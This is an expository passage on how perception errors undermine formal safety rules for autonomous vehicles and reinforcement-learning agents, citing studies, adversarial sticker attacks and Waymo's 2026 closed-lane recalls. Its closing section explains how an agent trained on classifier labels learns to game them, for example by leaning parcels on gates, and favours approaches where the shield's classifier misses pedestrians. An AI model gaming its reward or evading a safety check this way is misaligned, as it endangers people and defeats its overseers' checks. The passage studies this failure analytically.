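A mathematical theory describes when novelty detection can work. The learner is trained only on examples from known categories, and must then classify new examples from those categories and flag everything else. Roughly, the task is learnable if a single algorithm's error approaches that of the best available rule in every scenario under consideration as the training examples accumulate.

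Suppose the familiar objects in two towns are identical and sometimes produce a particular sensor reading. In the first town, novel objects never produce that reading, so the best rule accepts it as familiar. In the second, novel objects produce it ten times as often as familiar ones do, so the best rule flags it. The training data contain only familiar objects, so they look the same in both towns. However the algorithm treats the reading, it will be wrong in one town, and more examples of familiar objects would not change this.

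*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for success and concludes that there might be no algorithm that works in all scenarios, though some restricted ones are learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the earlier theory highly pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, in which one number of examples is enough for every problem in a class, from non-uniform learnability, a weaker requirement in which the number may vary with the problem. Several negative results become positive under the weaker requirement. However, it can guarantee that some amount of data will be enough without giving an engineer an amount that is safe for a town whose novelties nobody has seen.

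Larger models have become noticeably better at detecting novel images. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) used two collections of small images with similar but separate categories. They measured how often a detector gives a random novel image a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. The best earlier result was 85%, and a large network first trained on millions of other images reached 96%. Some of those other images probably showed the supposedly novel categories, so part of the gain may come from fewer things being new to the network, which is still useful for a vehicle.

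Novelty is also rare, so even a good detector can cause many needless stops. Suppose that one approach in 1,000 involves something new, and that a detector catches 95% of these cases but wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. A vehicle that stops for every flag would make more than 50 needless stops for each useful one.

### Cues that stop working

A classifier can also misjudge a familiar object in an unfamiliar setting. Training reinforces any pattern that predicts the right answer, even one unrelated to the object. If most pedestrians in the training pictures are walking on white stripes, a network that treats stripes as evidence of a pedestrian will score better on test pictures from the same streets. But it loses that cue in a town that marks its crossings with red brick. This kind of difference between training and use is called a distribution shift. In the Tempe case, people built in a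 similar cue by hand when they designed the software as if pedestrians crossed only at crossings.

Ordinary test scores can hide this completely. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, and compared it with an older network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs. Both scored 76.2% on ImageNet's own test. On household objects photographed at odd angles and in odd places, the older network fell to 32.6% and CLIP only to 72.3%. On sketches, the older network scored 25.2% and CLIP 60.2%.

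Broader data helped a great deal with this problem, though some of the improvement may have come simply from the internet containing plenty of sketches, which made them hardly a shift for CLIP.

Making a network larger also seems to help. Researchers sometimes test which cues a network uses by showing it pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People classify these pictures by shape 96% of the time. Most earlier networks did so 20% to 30% of the time, but the model in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reached 87%.

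A change of background can still cause classifiers to misidentify objects. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) sorted photographs of animals by their surroundings. One CLIP model recognised about 98% of polar bears on snow but about 71% of those on grass. Wang, Lin and colleagues had looked for backgrounds that gave CLIP trouble, so the 27-point drop is not typical of all shifts. They found that larger models and better training data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

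Models that answer questions about pictures in words have a related weakness, in that their knowledge of what is usual can override what is in the picture. For *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues altered familiar subjects, for instance by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked leading models to count. Average accuracy was 17.05%. It rose by 21 percentage points when they removed the background, which suggests that the models had been recognising the scene and giving the usual answer. The models tested date from early 2025, and today's may well do better. The test is relevant to the crossing because the dangerous cases there are also unusual ones, such as a pedestrian on a road where there are normally no pedestrians.

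### Inputs that someone has chosen

Accuracy on a test set is an average over pictures that nobody designed to be difficult. Someone who wants a wrong label can do far better than chance, and a simplified classifier shows why. Let it add up a million pixel values, each between 0 and 1, with a weight of 0.001 or −0.001 on each, and answer "pedestrian" if the total is above zero. Now change every pixel by at most 0.01, which is too little for a person to notice. If the changes are random, they mostly cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 0.01. If each change has the sign that lowers the total, they all add up:

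1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10

The chosen change is no larger than the random one at any pixel, but its effect is a thousand times as great. Real networks are not simple sums, but many respond to small changes enough like one for the same thing to happen. Tests with random noise therefore give little information about chosen inputs. Researchers call the deliberately altered input an adversarial example.

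An attacker can fool a classifier by altering a physical object, without access to the camera's pixels. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their classifier read it as a different sign in 84.8% of the frames. The classifier was a small network that processed one cropped sign at a time, and a full driving system with maps and several sensors would be harder to fool.

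The main defence is to generate such inputs during training and teach the network the right answers. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) pushed this method about as far as they could in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, their best network was right on about 94% of ordinary images and 74% of images under a standard set of attacks. Networks without the defence are right on almost 100% of ordinary images, so the defence somewhat lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and attacks still reduce accuracy by another 20 points.

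They also fitted curves to show how accuracy under attack grows with model size, data and computing power. The curves level off at about 90%. When they showed people the images that had fooled their best network, they estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too, because some of the altered images no longer match their labels. These flawed images therefore explain part of the gap between 74% and perfect accuracy, but most of the gap is the network's own error, since 74% is well short of 90%.

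Scale has done little for this problem without the special training. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports that an ordinary CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet falls from about 75% to zero when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 2 steps out of 255. Models from the same family were accurate on sketches and odd angles. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used the special training from the start, on internet-scale data, and improved accuracy under attack on ImageNet by about 20% over the previous best models, so large models can benefit if their developers pay for this training.

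An average error rate may describe ordinary traffic fairly, since in most towns nobody is trying to hide pedestrians from delivery vehicles. But it can't support the premise that labels are right in every situation the vehicle can meet, because the vehicle could meet a poster designed to hide pedestrians from its classifier.

### When is a person in the crossing?

The right label can be unclear even when a familiar kind of pedestrian is in clear view and no one is attacking the classifier. For example, a woman may stand at the kerb with one foot on the road, or a boy on the pavement may lean out over the first white stripe to look for traffic. Suppose ten people label the picture of the boy, and seven say he is in the crossing. Any classifier will then disagree with at least three of them.

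This limit has the same form as the irreducible error in the van example, but a sharper camera would not lower it. Everyone can already see exactly where the boy's shoulders are, but they have not agreed on what "in" means.

An engineer can settle what "in the crossing" means by choosing a definition, for instance that any part of the person's body is above the road surface between two painted lines. The disagreement then becomes a problem of measuring position. Moving the boundary half a metre back onto the pavement is safer. Some cases will still be borderline, but missing someone who stands half a metre from the road is rarely dangerous. The drawback is that the vehicle also waits for people who are only chatting at the kerb.

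For some purposes it makes sense to keep the disagreement. For *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected about 50 judgements on each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Networks trained on the spread of answers, rather than a single right answer, did better on unfamiliar images and under attack. For the crossing rule, however, someone still has to decide whether 70% counts as "true".

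Labellers also make plain mistakes. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a program to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets and had people check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in ImageNet's test images. If 3.3% of a test's labels are wrong, a perfect classifier would score at most 96.7%, and a classifier that had learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes could score higher.

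In street scenes, labellers can also miss objects entirely, because they must find each object before they can name it. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) examined a driving dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft. More than 70% of the scenes in its validation set, the part used to check trained models, had at least one object that the labellers had missed. If they missed a pedestrian, a detector that finds the pedestrian is penalised for a false alarm.

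More training data does not correct faults in a test set. Better models make those faults easier to see, because the faults account for a larger share of the models' apparent mistakes. *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reviewed every remaining error of a few top models on a version of ImageNet that accepts several answers per picture, where the best models scored over 97%. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes were not mistakes, and the question in the title is typical of the disputes. But about 40% were obviously wrong to a human reviewer, so vague words and careless labels do not explain all the remaining errors.

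### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, spent much of 2026 on the seemingly easy problem of recognizing when a lane is closed. Its cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones, though the company reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have.

Waymo described the first incidents in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). One car in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more on 19 April, failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents, and in June it decided to recall all 3,871 cars that could use freeways without a driver. New software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight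 against other hazards, and slow the car whenever the software detected that the car might be in one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. The last three came days after another software update, which Waymo had released to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (November recall notice, quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Cones marked the lanes as closed on 9 November too.

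California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. In a statement in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department cited "recurring incursions" into zones where construction workers were present, including one in which three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. It also cited a car that appeared to try to get around a highway patrol traffic break, in which police cars hold back the traffic behind them. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the Burlingame incursion to 5 November, and it is unclear how that incident relates to the three entries that Waymo reported for 9 November. Waymo then took its driverless cars off freeways in every city. Before the cars return to California's freeways, the department wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones,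 emergency vehicles and other hazards.

It is not publicly known whether perception, mapping or planning was at fault. For Phoenix, the filing describes a failure to recognise signs, which points to perception. But the closures were planned, so an up-to-date map could have kept the cars away even if they did not recognise the signs, and Waymo's remedy included operational changes to identify such zones beforehand. In the May incidents, according to the filing, the software wrongly prioritised other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. The cars may therefore have mislabelled the zone, or labelled it correctly and driven in anyway. The wording that Wilkins quotes about the later incidents, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, also allows either explanation.

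Suppose a shield had enforced the rule "never enter a closed lane" using the software's label *closed*. If the software had the right label but ranked some other hazard higher, the shield could have kept the cars out, provided they had another safe option. If the label was wrong, the shield would have let every one of them through. Slowing down when the car might be in a construction zone partly addresses the problem of wrong labels, because it doesn't wait for a definite label.

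A closed lane is also harder to recognise than the cones that mark it. Each cone is a solid, brightly coloured object that a detector should find easily. Recognising the closure requires knowing what a row of cones and the gaps between them mean by convention, and road crews lay out the rows differently at each site. This may be why two rounds of new software did not end the incidents, but that is a guess. It is also unclear whether the June software made the incidents rarer, because there were only eleven and the number of miles driven is not stated.

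Waymo has had the same difficulty elsewhere. Federal regulators are examining why its cars passed stopped school buses, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of those violations happened after the company believed it had fixed the problem. On the same day that Waymo filed the recall for closed lanes, it filed a second one over a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished the update for the second recall on 6 November. The recall for closed lanes covers 4,488 cars. By 30 November, Waymo had reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, and its only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

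## How a wrong label passes through a formal rule

An automaton processes a wrong label exactly as it processes a right one. Some wrong labels stop mattering within a second, while others permanently determine the monitor's verdict. How long the error matters depends on the rule as much as on the classifier.

### One missed pedestrian

Under the stricter crossing rule, the vehicle must hold back while a pedestrian is in the crossing and for two steps afterwards. Suppose a pedestrian is in the crossing at step 2 and the classifier misses them. Every other label is right, and the vehicle enters at step 4.

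| Step | Truth | Correct state | Labels | Monitor's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {} | Free to enter | {} | Free to enter |
| 2 | {*ped*} | Two steps to wait | {} | Free to enter |
| 3 | {} | One step to wait | {} | Free to enter |
| 4 | {*enter*} | Broken | {*enter*} | Free to enter |
| 5 | {} | Broken | {} | Free to enter |

Every label from step 3 onwards is correct, but the monitor is still wrong at step 5 and every later step. It stores only its current state and keeps no record of step 2, so a clearer picture later can't correct the mistake.

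If the vehicle had waited one more step before entering, the correct state at step 4 would have been "free to enter", and the two columns would have agreed again. The automaton keeps a record of a pedestrian for only two steps, so an error that does no harm in that time has no later effect.

A false positive can have the opposite effect. If the labels show a pedestrian who isn't there just as the vehicle passes the line, the monitor moves to "broken" although the crossing was empty. Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister (2021), in *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?*, use the term "bad prefix" for a finite sequence that violates a rule however it continues. Once a monitor has read a bad prefix, it never changes its verdict, even if the prefix contained a wrong label.

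Reward machines have the same weakness. *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Nodari and Cerutti, 2023) describes a simulated agent that sees a playing-card suit and an arrow in one room. The suit tells it what to collect, and the arrow tells it which other room to collect it from. If a club is mislabeled as a spade when the agent first sees it, the reward machine moves to the state for collecting a spade, and the agent fails even if every later label is right.

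Kauffman and colleagues ask which rules can survive such damage in general. They study messages that go astray between a system and its monitor, such as data from a Mars rover that arrive out of order. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) has since presented a logic for comparing such results. It covers four types of damage to a sequence: losing an item, repeating one, swapping two neighbours, and corruption, which replaces one item with another. A rule is immune to a type of damage if that damage cannot change the verdict. Even when a rule is not immune, a single verdict can be trustworthy, meaning it is certain to be correct despite the damage.

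Repeats and swaps do not affect the basic crossing rule, because it depends only on whether {*enter*, *ped*} ever occurs. Losing an item can hide a violation but cannot create a false one, so a verdict of "broken" is still trustworthy. Wrong labels are corruptions, which can both hide real violations and create false ones.

Kauffman and colleagues proved that a rule immune to one instance of a type of damage is immune to any number. Corruption replaces one item in a sequence with another, so repeated corruption can turn any finite sequence into any other of the same length. A rule immune to corruption would therefore have to give all sequences of the same length the same verdict, whatever happened on the road. Kauffman and colleagues also found that many of the most common rules can be monitored over unreliable channels, but the argument about corruption limits how far that finding applies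 to perception.

Some rules tolerate any finite number of errors in the record. An example is "the vehicle returns to its depot again and again, forever", whose truth does not depend on the first million steps. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) describes such recurrence rules as naturally immune to lost events. But no monitor can give a final verdict on this rule, because every finite record is compatible with the rule being kept and with it being broken.

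### Ten labels a second

Suppose a classifier gives a wrong label once in 10,000 times and the vehicle needs ten labels a second. An hour then contains 36,000 labels. If the errors are independent, the chance that every label is right is

0.9999³⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03

A classifier that is right 99.99% of the time therefore makes an average of 3.6 errors an hour, so the premise of perfect labels holds in only about one hour out of 37. There is an even chance of an error within the first 12 minutes. A 99% chance of an error-free hour would require an error rate of about 1 in 3.6 million, and the same chance of an error-free year of eight-hour days would require about 1 in 10 billion. These figures are for one proposition. With five propositions, the original error rate would produce an average of 18 errors an hour.

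This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful. Two camera frames taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a classifier that misses a man in a grey coat in one frame will probably miss him in the next. If errors instead come in unbroken runs of 100 labels, or ten seconds, with the same overall rate of 1 in 10,000, a run begins about once every 28 hours, and the chance of an error-free hour rises to about 96%.

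Errors that come in runs are worse for the pedestrian, though. If the vehicle labels the crossing 30 times in the last three seconds of its approach and its errors are independent, the chance that all 30 labels miss someone standing there is 1 in 10¹²⁰. That chance is so small that it is better evidence against independence than for the vehicle's safety. If errors come in runs of 100 labels, the chance is about 1 in 14,000.

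Clustering also defeats majority voting, the obvious remedy. If errors are independent, a majority vote over five consecutive labels reduces the error rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100 billion. But if all five labels come from the same run of errors, the vote gives the wrong label too. Errors can also coincide between separate classifiers, which weakens systems that use one to catch the other's mistakes.

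The figures for an error-free hour give the chance that the perfect-label theorem applies, not the chance that the vehicle obeys its rule.

### Rules that need only half of a perfect classifier

The crossing rule, "never enter while occupied," requires only that the classifier have no false negatives, which is less than the theorem assumes. Suppose the classifier never misses a pedestrian but sometimes reports one who isn't there, and the vehicle knows exactly when it passes the line. If the vehicle ever entered with a pedestrian present, the sequence of labels would contain {*enter*, *ped*}, which violates the rule. So whenever the labels satisfy the rule, the vehicle's actual behavior does too.

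A simple test gives the requirement for other rules. Rewrite the rule so that each "not" applies to a single proposition. The crossing rule becomes

G (¬*enter* ∨ ¬*ped*)

The guarantee requires a proposition's label to have no false negatives if the proposition appears only with a "not", no false positives if it appears only without one, and neither kind of error if it appears both ways. In the stricter rule with two steps of waiting, *ped* appears only with a "not", so that rule also tolerates false positives for *ped*.

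A second rule could protect the cars behind by forbidding the vehicle to brake hard unless a pedestrian is in the crossing. The formula is G (¬*brake* ∨ *ped*), where *ped* appears without a "not". If the vehicle brakes hard for a pedestrian who isn't there, it breaks the rule even though, according to its labels, it complied. A vehicle under both rules needs a classifier that neither misses pedestrians nor reports absent ones. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking came from the same conflict between braking for pedestrians and avoiding false alarms.

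A delivery vehicle also has to get across, so its specification needs "eventually cross", or F *enter*. This formula does not contain *ped*, so false positives can't make a verdict of "satisfied" wrong, but they can prevent the vehicle from ever satisfying the formula. In the extreme case, the label is always "occupied". It then has no false negatives, which is all the safety rule requires of it, but a vehicle that obeys the rule never enters a crossing and so never delivers a parcel on the other side.

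Between the extremes, false positives delay the vehicle. Suppose it enters only after 30 consecutive labels of "clear", and the crossing is empty. If 1% of the labels are independent false positives, the average wait is 3.5 seconds, barely more than the minimum of three. At 10% it is 23 seconds, and at 50% it is nearly seven years. These figures don't apply if the errors cluster. A radar ghost may last as long as the vehicle stands there, so the wait might never end.

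One-sided accuracy is often much easier to achieve than perfection, because engineers can lower the threshold at which the classifier reports a pedestrian. But removing every false negative is still demanding, because the classifier must answer "occupied" whenever something could conceal a person, such as the parked van or ordinary fog. The vehicle's usefulness under this requirement therefore depends on how often it can see the whole crossing.

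### What a detection is worth

Even an accurate sensor can be wrong in a large share of its detections if what it detects is rare. Parac and colleagues give an example from the grid of offices, where two of the 108 squares have coffee machines. The coffee sensor has 99% sensitivity, meaning it detects 99% of coffee machines, and 99% specificity, meaning it reports no machine on 99% of the other squares.

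Imagine 10,800 visits spread evenly over the grid. The agent is at a coffee machine on 200 of them, and the sensor fires on 198. On the other 10,600 visits, it fires falsely 106 times. Of the 304 detections, 198 are real, so the probability that coffee is present when the sensor fires is only

198 / 304 ≈ 0.65

This calculation applies Bayes' rule, with a prior (starting probability) of 2/108. If a pedestrian were present for one in 1,000 crossing labels, only 9% of the same sensor's detections would be correct.

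The effect on a rule again depends on which error the rule can tolerate. For the basic crossing rule, ten false alarms for each real pedestrian are a nuisance. In the coffee task, a detection moves the reward machine to the state "has coffee", so after a false detection the agent walks to the office without coffee. A system that turns each detection into a definite label makes this mistake about a third of the time.

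The 0.65 also depends on the agent visiting all squares equally often. An agent that has learned where the coffee machines are will visit them more often, which raises the prior and makes each detection more reliable, while an agent that avoids them lowers both. A designer therefore needs to know how often the agent visits the machines, in addition to the sensor's 99% accuracy.

### Tracking the automaton with probabilities

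One response is to treat the automaton's state as uncertain. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) develops this approach in detail, building on the 2022 paper by Li and colleagues. The true labelling function still defines the rewards, but the agent cannot consult it and instead has a model that estimates labels, or something similar, from the agent's history of observations and actions.

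They prove that this problem is equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that must act without seeing the full state of the world. The hidden state consists of the state of the surroundings and the state of the reward machine. An uncertain label matters only because it makes the reward machine's state uncertain.

Two further theorems concern how much labels can help. Replacing the labelling model, even with a better one, does not change which behaviour is best, because the model calculates its outputs from observations the agent already has. A good model only makes that behaviour easier to learn. Access to the true labels also changes nothing if the agent observes the full state, but it can help if part of the state is hidden. For example, suppose the world is in one of two states that look identical, and each state rewards a different action.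 An agent without true labels can only guess and is right half the time, but with them it would know which state it is in.

Li and colleagues compare three ways of tracking the machine's state. The naive method turns each estimate into a definite label and moves the machine accordingly, so it keeps no record of doubt. Independent belief updating keeps a probability for each machine state, called a belief. At each step it calculates

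new belief in u = Σ (old belief in v) × (probability of labels σ)

where the sum covers every state v and set of labels σ that lead to u. This treats the labelling model's errors at different steps as independent. Temporal dependency modelling instead trains a network to predict the machine's state directly from the whole history, so it can learn that successive errors are linked.

For example, a gold-mining robot must dig up gold somewhere on a grid and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite, which is worthless. The robot's model gives one pyrite square a 60% chance of holding gold. The naive method treats 60% as "gold", so the robot typically digs there and goes straight to the depot with nothing of value.

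If the robot updates its belief as though each dig were independent, it digs in the same place again and again. Suppose its model gives a square a 30% chance of holding gold. After one dig, its belief that it has gold is 0.3. After two it is 0.51, and after k digs it is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is over 0.97 after ten. But either every dig there yields gold or none does, so the correct belief stays at 0.3. In this environment, Li and colleagues account for the dependency between digs by updating the belief only on the first dig at a square. The robot then digs in several different places.

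In the traffic-light environment, an agent drives through a junction to fetch a package and then returns home. The agent's camera faces forwards, so the agent cannot see the light when reversing through the junction. The light is red less than half the time, so the naive method always labels a reversing run as "no violation". The agent learns to reverse through the junction, even on red. Both methods that keep probabilities account for the risk, and agents using them learn to wait for green.

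The ranking reverses in the kitchen environment. A cleaning robot must make sure that three chores are done, each of which has a one-in-three chance of being done already. It can't tell which are done until it enters the kitchen. Independent updating treats each step outside as a new one-in-three chance, so after t steps the robot's belief that a given chore has been done is 1 − (2/3)ᵗ. That exceeds 98% after ten steps, and the robot wanders around outside without ever going in. The naive method happens to work better because it rounds one in three down to "not done", which is often wrong but sends the robot into the kitchen to check. Keeping probabilities therefore doesn't prevent failure if the updating rule is wrong.

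Independent updating can also fail to use good evidence. In another example, an agent's first observation leaves a 50% chance that the machine has moved to a final state, and its second shows that this cannot have happened. The agent's belief should then fall to zero, but the updating rule has no path out of the final state, so it keeps the belief at 50% or more. The monitor's "broken" state has no way out either, though it holds a definite verdict instead of a probability.

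Li and colleagues call a tracking method consistent if some ideal labelling model would make its beliefs exactly right. All three methods are consistent when the agent sees the full state, but only temporal dependency modelling is consistent in general. The proof uses a model that outputs the correct belief as the ideal one, but it doesn't show that training will find such a model.

The experiments provide better support. Besides the three environments above, Li and colleagues tested a simulated robot car that must touch a pillar of a named colour. They trained the labelling models for the traffic light, kitchen and car on 2,000 correctly labelled episodes each. In all four environments, an agent using temporal dependency modelling performed about as well as one with access to the true labelling function. An agent that used memory but no reward machine made little progress in any of them.

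All three methods worked with the pillars. The labels were most uncertain at the maximum distance that counted as touching, and the car learned to move closer.

The 2024 experiment also tested whether a general-purpose model could supply the labels without special training. OpenAI's GPT-4o was given pictures of the traffic-light grid and asked for the colour of the square that contained the agent. With the naive method and with independent updating, it tracked the machine's state nearly as well as a purpose-built classifier. The pictures were clean computer drawings, and the test used 100 recorded runs of an agent that moved at random, so the result is weak evidence about real streets. Much stronger models now exist, but none could read the colour of a light outside the picture.

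The best method trains a network to predict the states of one particular reward machine, so each new task needs new training. Li and colleagues also warn that the method may perform poorly if some transitions are too rare to learn. The transition to "broken" would be one of these, because a delivery vehicle very rarely enters an occupied crossing. Even a more accurate belief does not restore the original theorem. It might assign a 2% chance that the rule is already broken, and turning such probabilities into a guarantee requires probabilistic verification.

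### How much noise trained agents tolerate

Nodari and Cerutti tested how wrong labels affect agents trained only with correct ones. They trained ten agents in each of two simulated environments, using a correct reward machine, until every agent succeeded every time. They then altered each set of labels with a fixed probability, removing one label or replacing it with a random one, and ran 1,000 episodes per agent.

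In CookieWorld, the agent presses a button that makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms and must then find it. SymbolWorld is the environment with the suits and arrows.

| Chance of altering the labels at each step | Success in CookieWorld | Success in SymbolWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 98.28% | 99.91% |
| 10% | 84.24% | 99.30% |
| 30% | 61.35% | 96.58% |
| 50% | 45.18% | 92.87% |

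In these results, a wrong label usually did not cause the task to fail. A successful CookieWorld run took about 36 steps, so at 1% noise roughly 30% of runs of that length would have contained at least one altered set of labels, yet only 1.7% of runs failed. Most errors evidently occurred when the machine's next state did not depend on them, or when the agent could still recover.

In CookieWorld, the agents that failed had still not found the cookie after 500 steps, which is consistent with a machine stuck in the wrong state. In SymbolWorld, every failure came from collecting the wrong symbol. Nodari and Cerutti attribute the high scores in SymbolWorld partly to the fact that an error must occur when the agent first reads its instructions to do harm, and random noise rarely causes one at that moment. A classifier that consistently mistakes clubs for spades would make the error at that moment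 every time, so the scores probably overstate how well these agents would cope with a real classifier.

Parac and colleagues study a harder problem, in which the agent must learn the reward machine itself from noisy labels. Their method, Prob-IRM, converts each detection into a probability with Bayes' rule and samples ten possible label sequences from each run. A logic-learning program then searches for a simple machine that accepts the successes and rejects the failures. The program can leave examples unexplained for a penalty, so it does not have to fit every sensor error. While acting, the agent tracks the machine's state by independent belief updating.

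The method relies on the strong assumptions that each event's probability depends only on its own sensor's output and that the agent knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded. In most of the experiments, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy.

The experiments used detections that were right 100%, 90% and 80% of the time. Even at 80%, the sensor gives the correct output on about 99.5% of all steps, because the prior is only 2/108.

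Prob-IRM solved the coffee task, and a version that also required collecting mail, at all three levels. It ended up performing about as well as an agent with a correct, handwritten machine, but took longer to train. On a task that required visiting four places in order, it succeeded at 100% and 90% but did worse at 80% because of one particularly difficult set of maps. It also solved three tasks with moving coloured balls at every noise level. An earlier method that ignores noise did well on most tasks with perfect labels but much worse with noisy ones. A learner with memory but no machine failed all three office tasks.

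When detections were right 80% of the time, agents performed well on sequences of up to three places, began to struggle at four, and did drastically worse at five. Parac and colleagues explain that the chance of an error-free successful run shrinks exponentially with task length, which leaves the learner too few clean examples.

Small probabilities can accumulate even when a sensor detects nothing. In the coffee example with the 99% sensor, a step without a detection still leaves a probability of about 0.0002 that coffee was there. If the updates treat each step as independent, the belief that the agent has coffee reaches about 9% over a 500-step episode without a single detection. When Parac and colleagues made all the relevant sensors noisy, the learned machine surprisingly outperformed the handwritten one, apparently because of this kind of build-up. In the handwritten machine, belief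 drifted towards "task complete", which could end an episode too early. The learned machine slowed the drift.

They acknowledge that their way of updating beliefs has the flaw that Li and colleagues identified. An agent that stays beside a possible coffee machine and receives the same uncertain label three times raises its belief from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96, without any new evidence. They report that this had little practical effect in their experiments. That may not hold in other settings, such as the kitchen robot's, where the environment rewarded an agent for standing still.

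Definite labels were fragile in a different way, because they depended on the probability threshold. When detections were right 80% of the time, counting an event as real if its probability exceeded 0.7 worked well. A threshold of 0.9 rejected every detection, so the agent could not learn a machine.

In the most realistic test, Parac and colleagues replaced the artificial noise with simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. The classifiers' average F1 score, which combines missed and false detections and is 1 for a perfect classifier, varied by event, from 0.59 for decorations to 0.95 for mail. Prob-IRM came close to the handwritten machine, but both fell short of the best possible performance because even a correct automaton could not make up for the classifiers' errors.

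All these methods still need some correct information about what happened. Li and colleagues give the agent true rewards during training, and Parac and colleagues tell it whether each episode succeeded. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* needs neither a given automaton nor given labels, but it learns both from correct rewards. For a delivery, that information is easy to obtain because the customer can confirm that the parcel arrived. For the crossing rule, someone has to know whether a pedestrian was there when the vehicle entered, even when the vehicle's sensors missed the pedestrian.

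## Why an agent's own choices can raise the classifier's error rate

In the experiments with artificially altered labels, the error rate stayed the same whatever the agent did. A real classifier tends to err in particular places, at particular angles and in particular light, so its error rate depends on where the agent goes. Let w(s) be 1 if the label is wrong in state s and 0 if it is right, and let d(s) be the share of time the agent spends in s. The error rate in use is then

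Σ d(s) · w(s)

A test set gives the classifier's error rate for only one distribution of inputs, d. When the agent adopts a new policy (a new way of choosing actions), d changes, and the error rate can change with it even though the classifier is the same.

An agent's choices can also improve its labels. The simulated robot car that had to touch coloured pillars learned to move closer to them, where its labels were more certain. But the agent that reversed through a junction could not see the traffic light with its camera, which made its labels useless.

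### How selection concentrates errors

Suppose a company trains a vehicle to leave parcels at front doors, and rewards it whenever a classifier labels the camera's image "delivered". The vehicle can leave a parcel in 10,000 ways, of which 100 are proper deliveries. The classifier is wrong on 1% of the proper deliveries and 1% of the rest.

While the vehicle is still choosing at random, 1% of its labels are wrong. The classifier assigns the label "delivered" to 99 of the 100 proper deliveries and to 99 of the 9,900 others. Once the vehicle has learned to choose only among these 198, half of its labels are wrong. If only 10 of the 10,000 ways were proper deliveries, 91% would be wrong.

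Training may also favor some of the 198 over others. If an agent can get the label faster by leaning a parcel on the gate than by carrying it to the door, it earns more reward per hour at the gate. The share of wrong labels can then approach 100%, even though the classifier would still score 99% on the original test.

An agent with more states to choose from can also find an error more easily. Suppose a pedestrian is in the crossing, and the classifier has a 1% chance of wrongly outputting "clear" at any given position the vehicle could approach from. If there are 100 positions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gives "clear" is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 500 positions, it is over 99%.

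A shield that relies on the same labels does not remove the problem. If a learning agent gets more reward for arriving sooner, and the shield stops it only when the label is "occupied", then the agent gets more reward on approaches where the classifier misses people than on those where it detects them.

### Drift, training and attack

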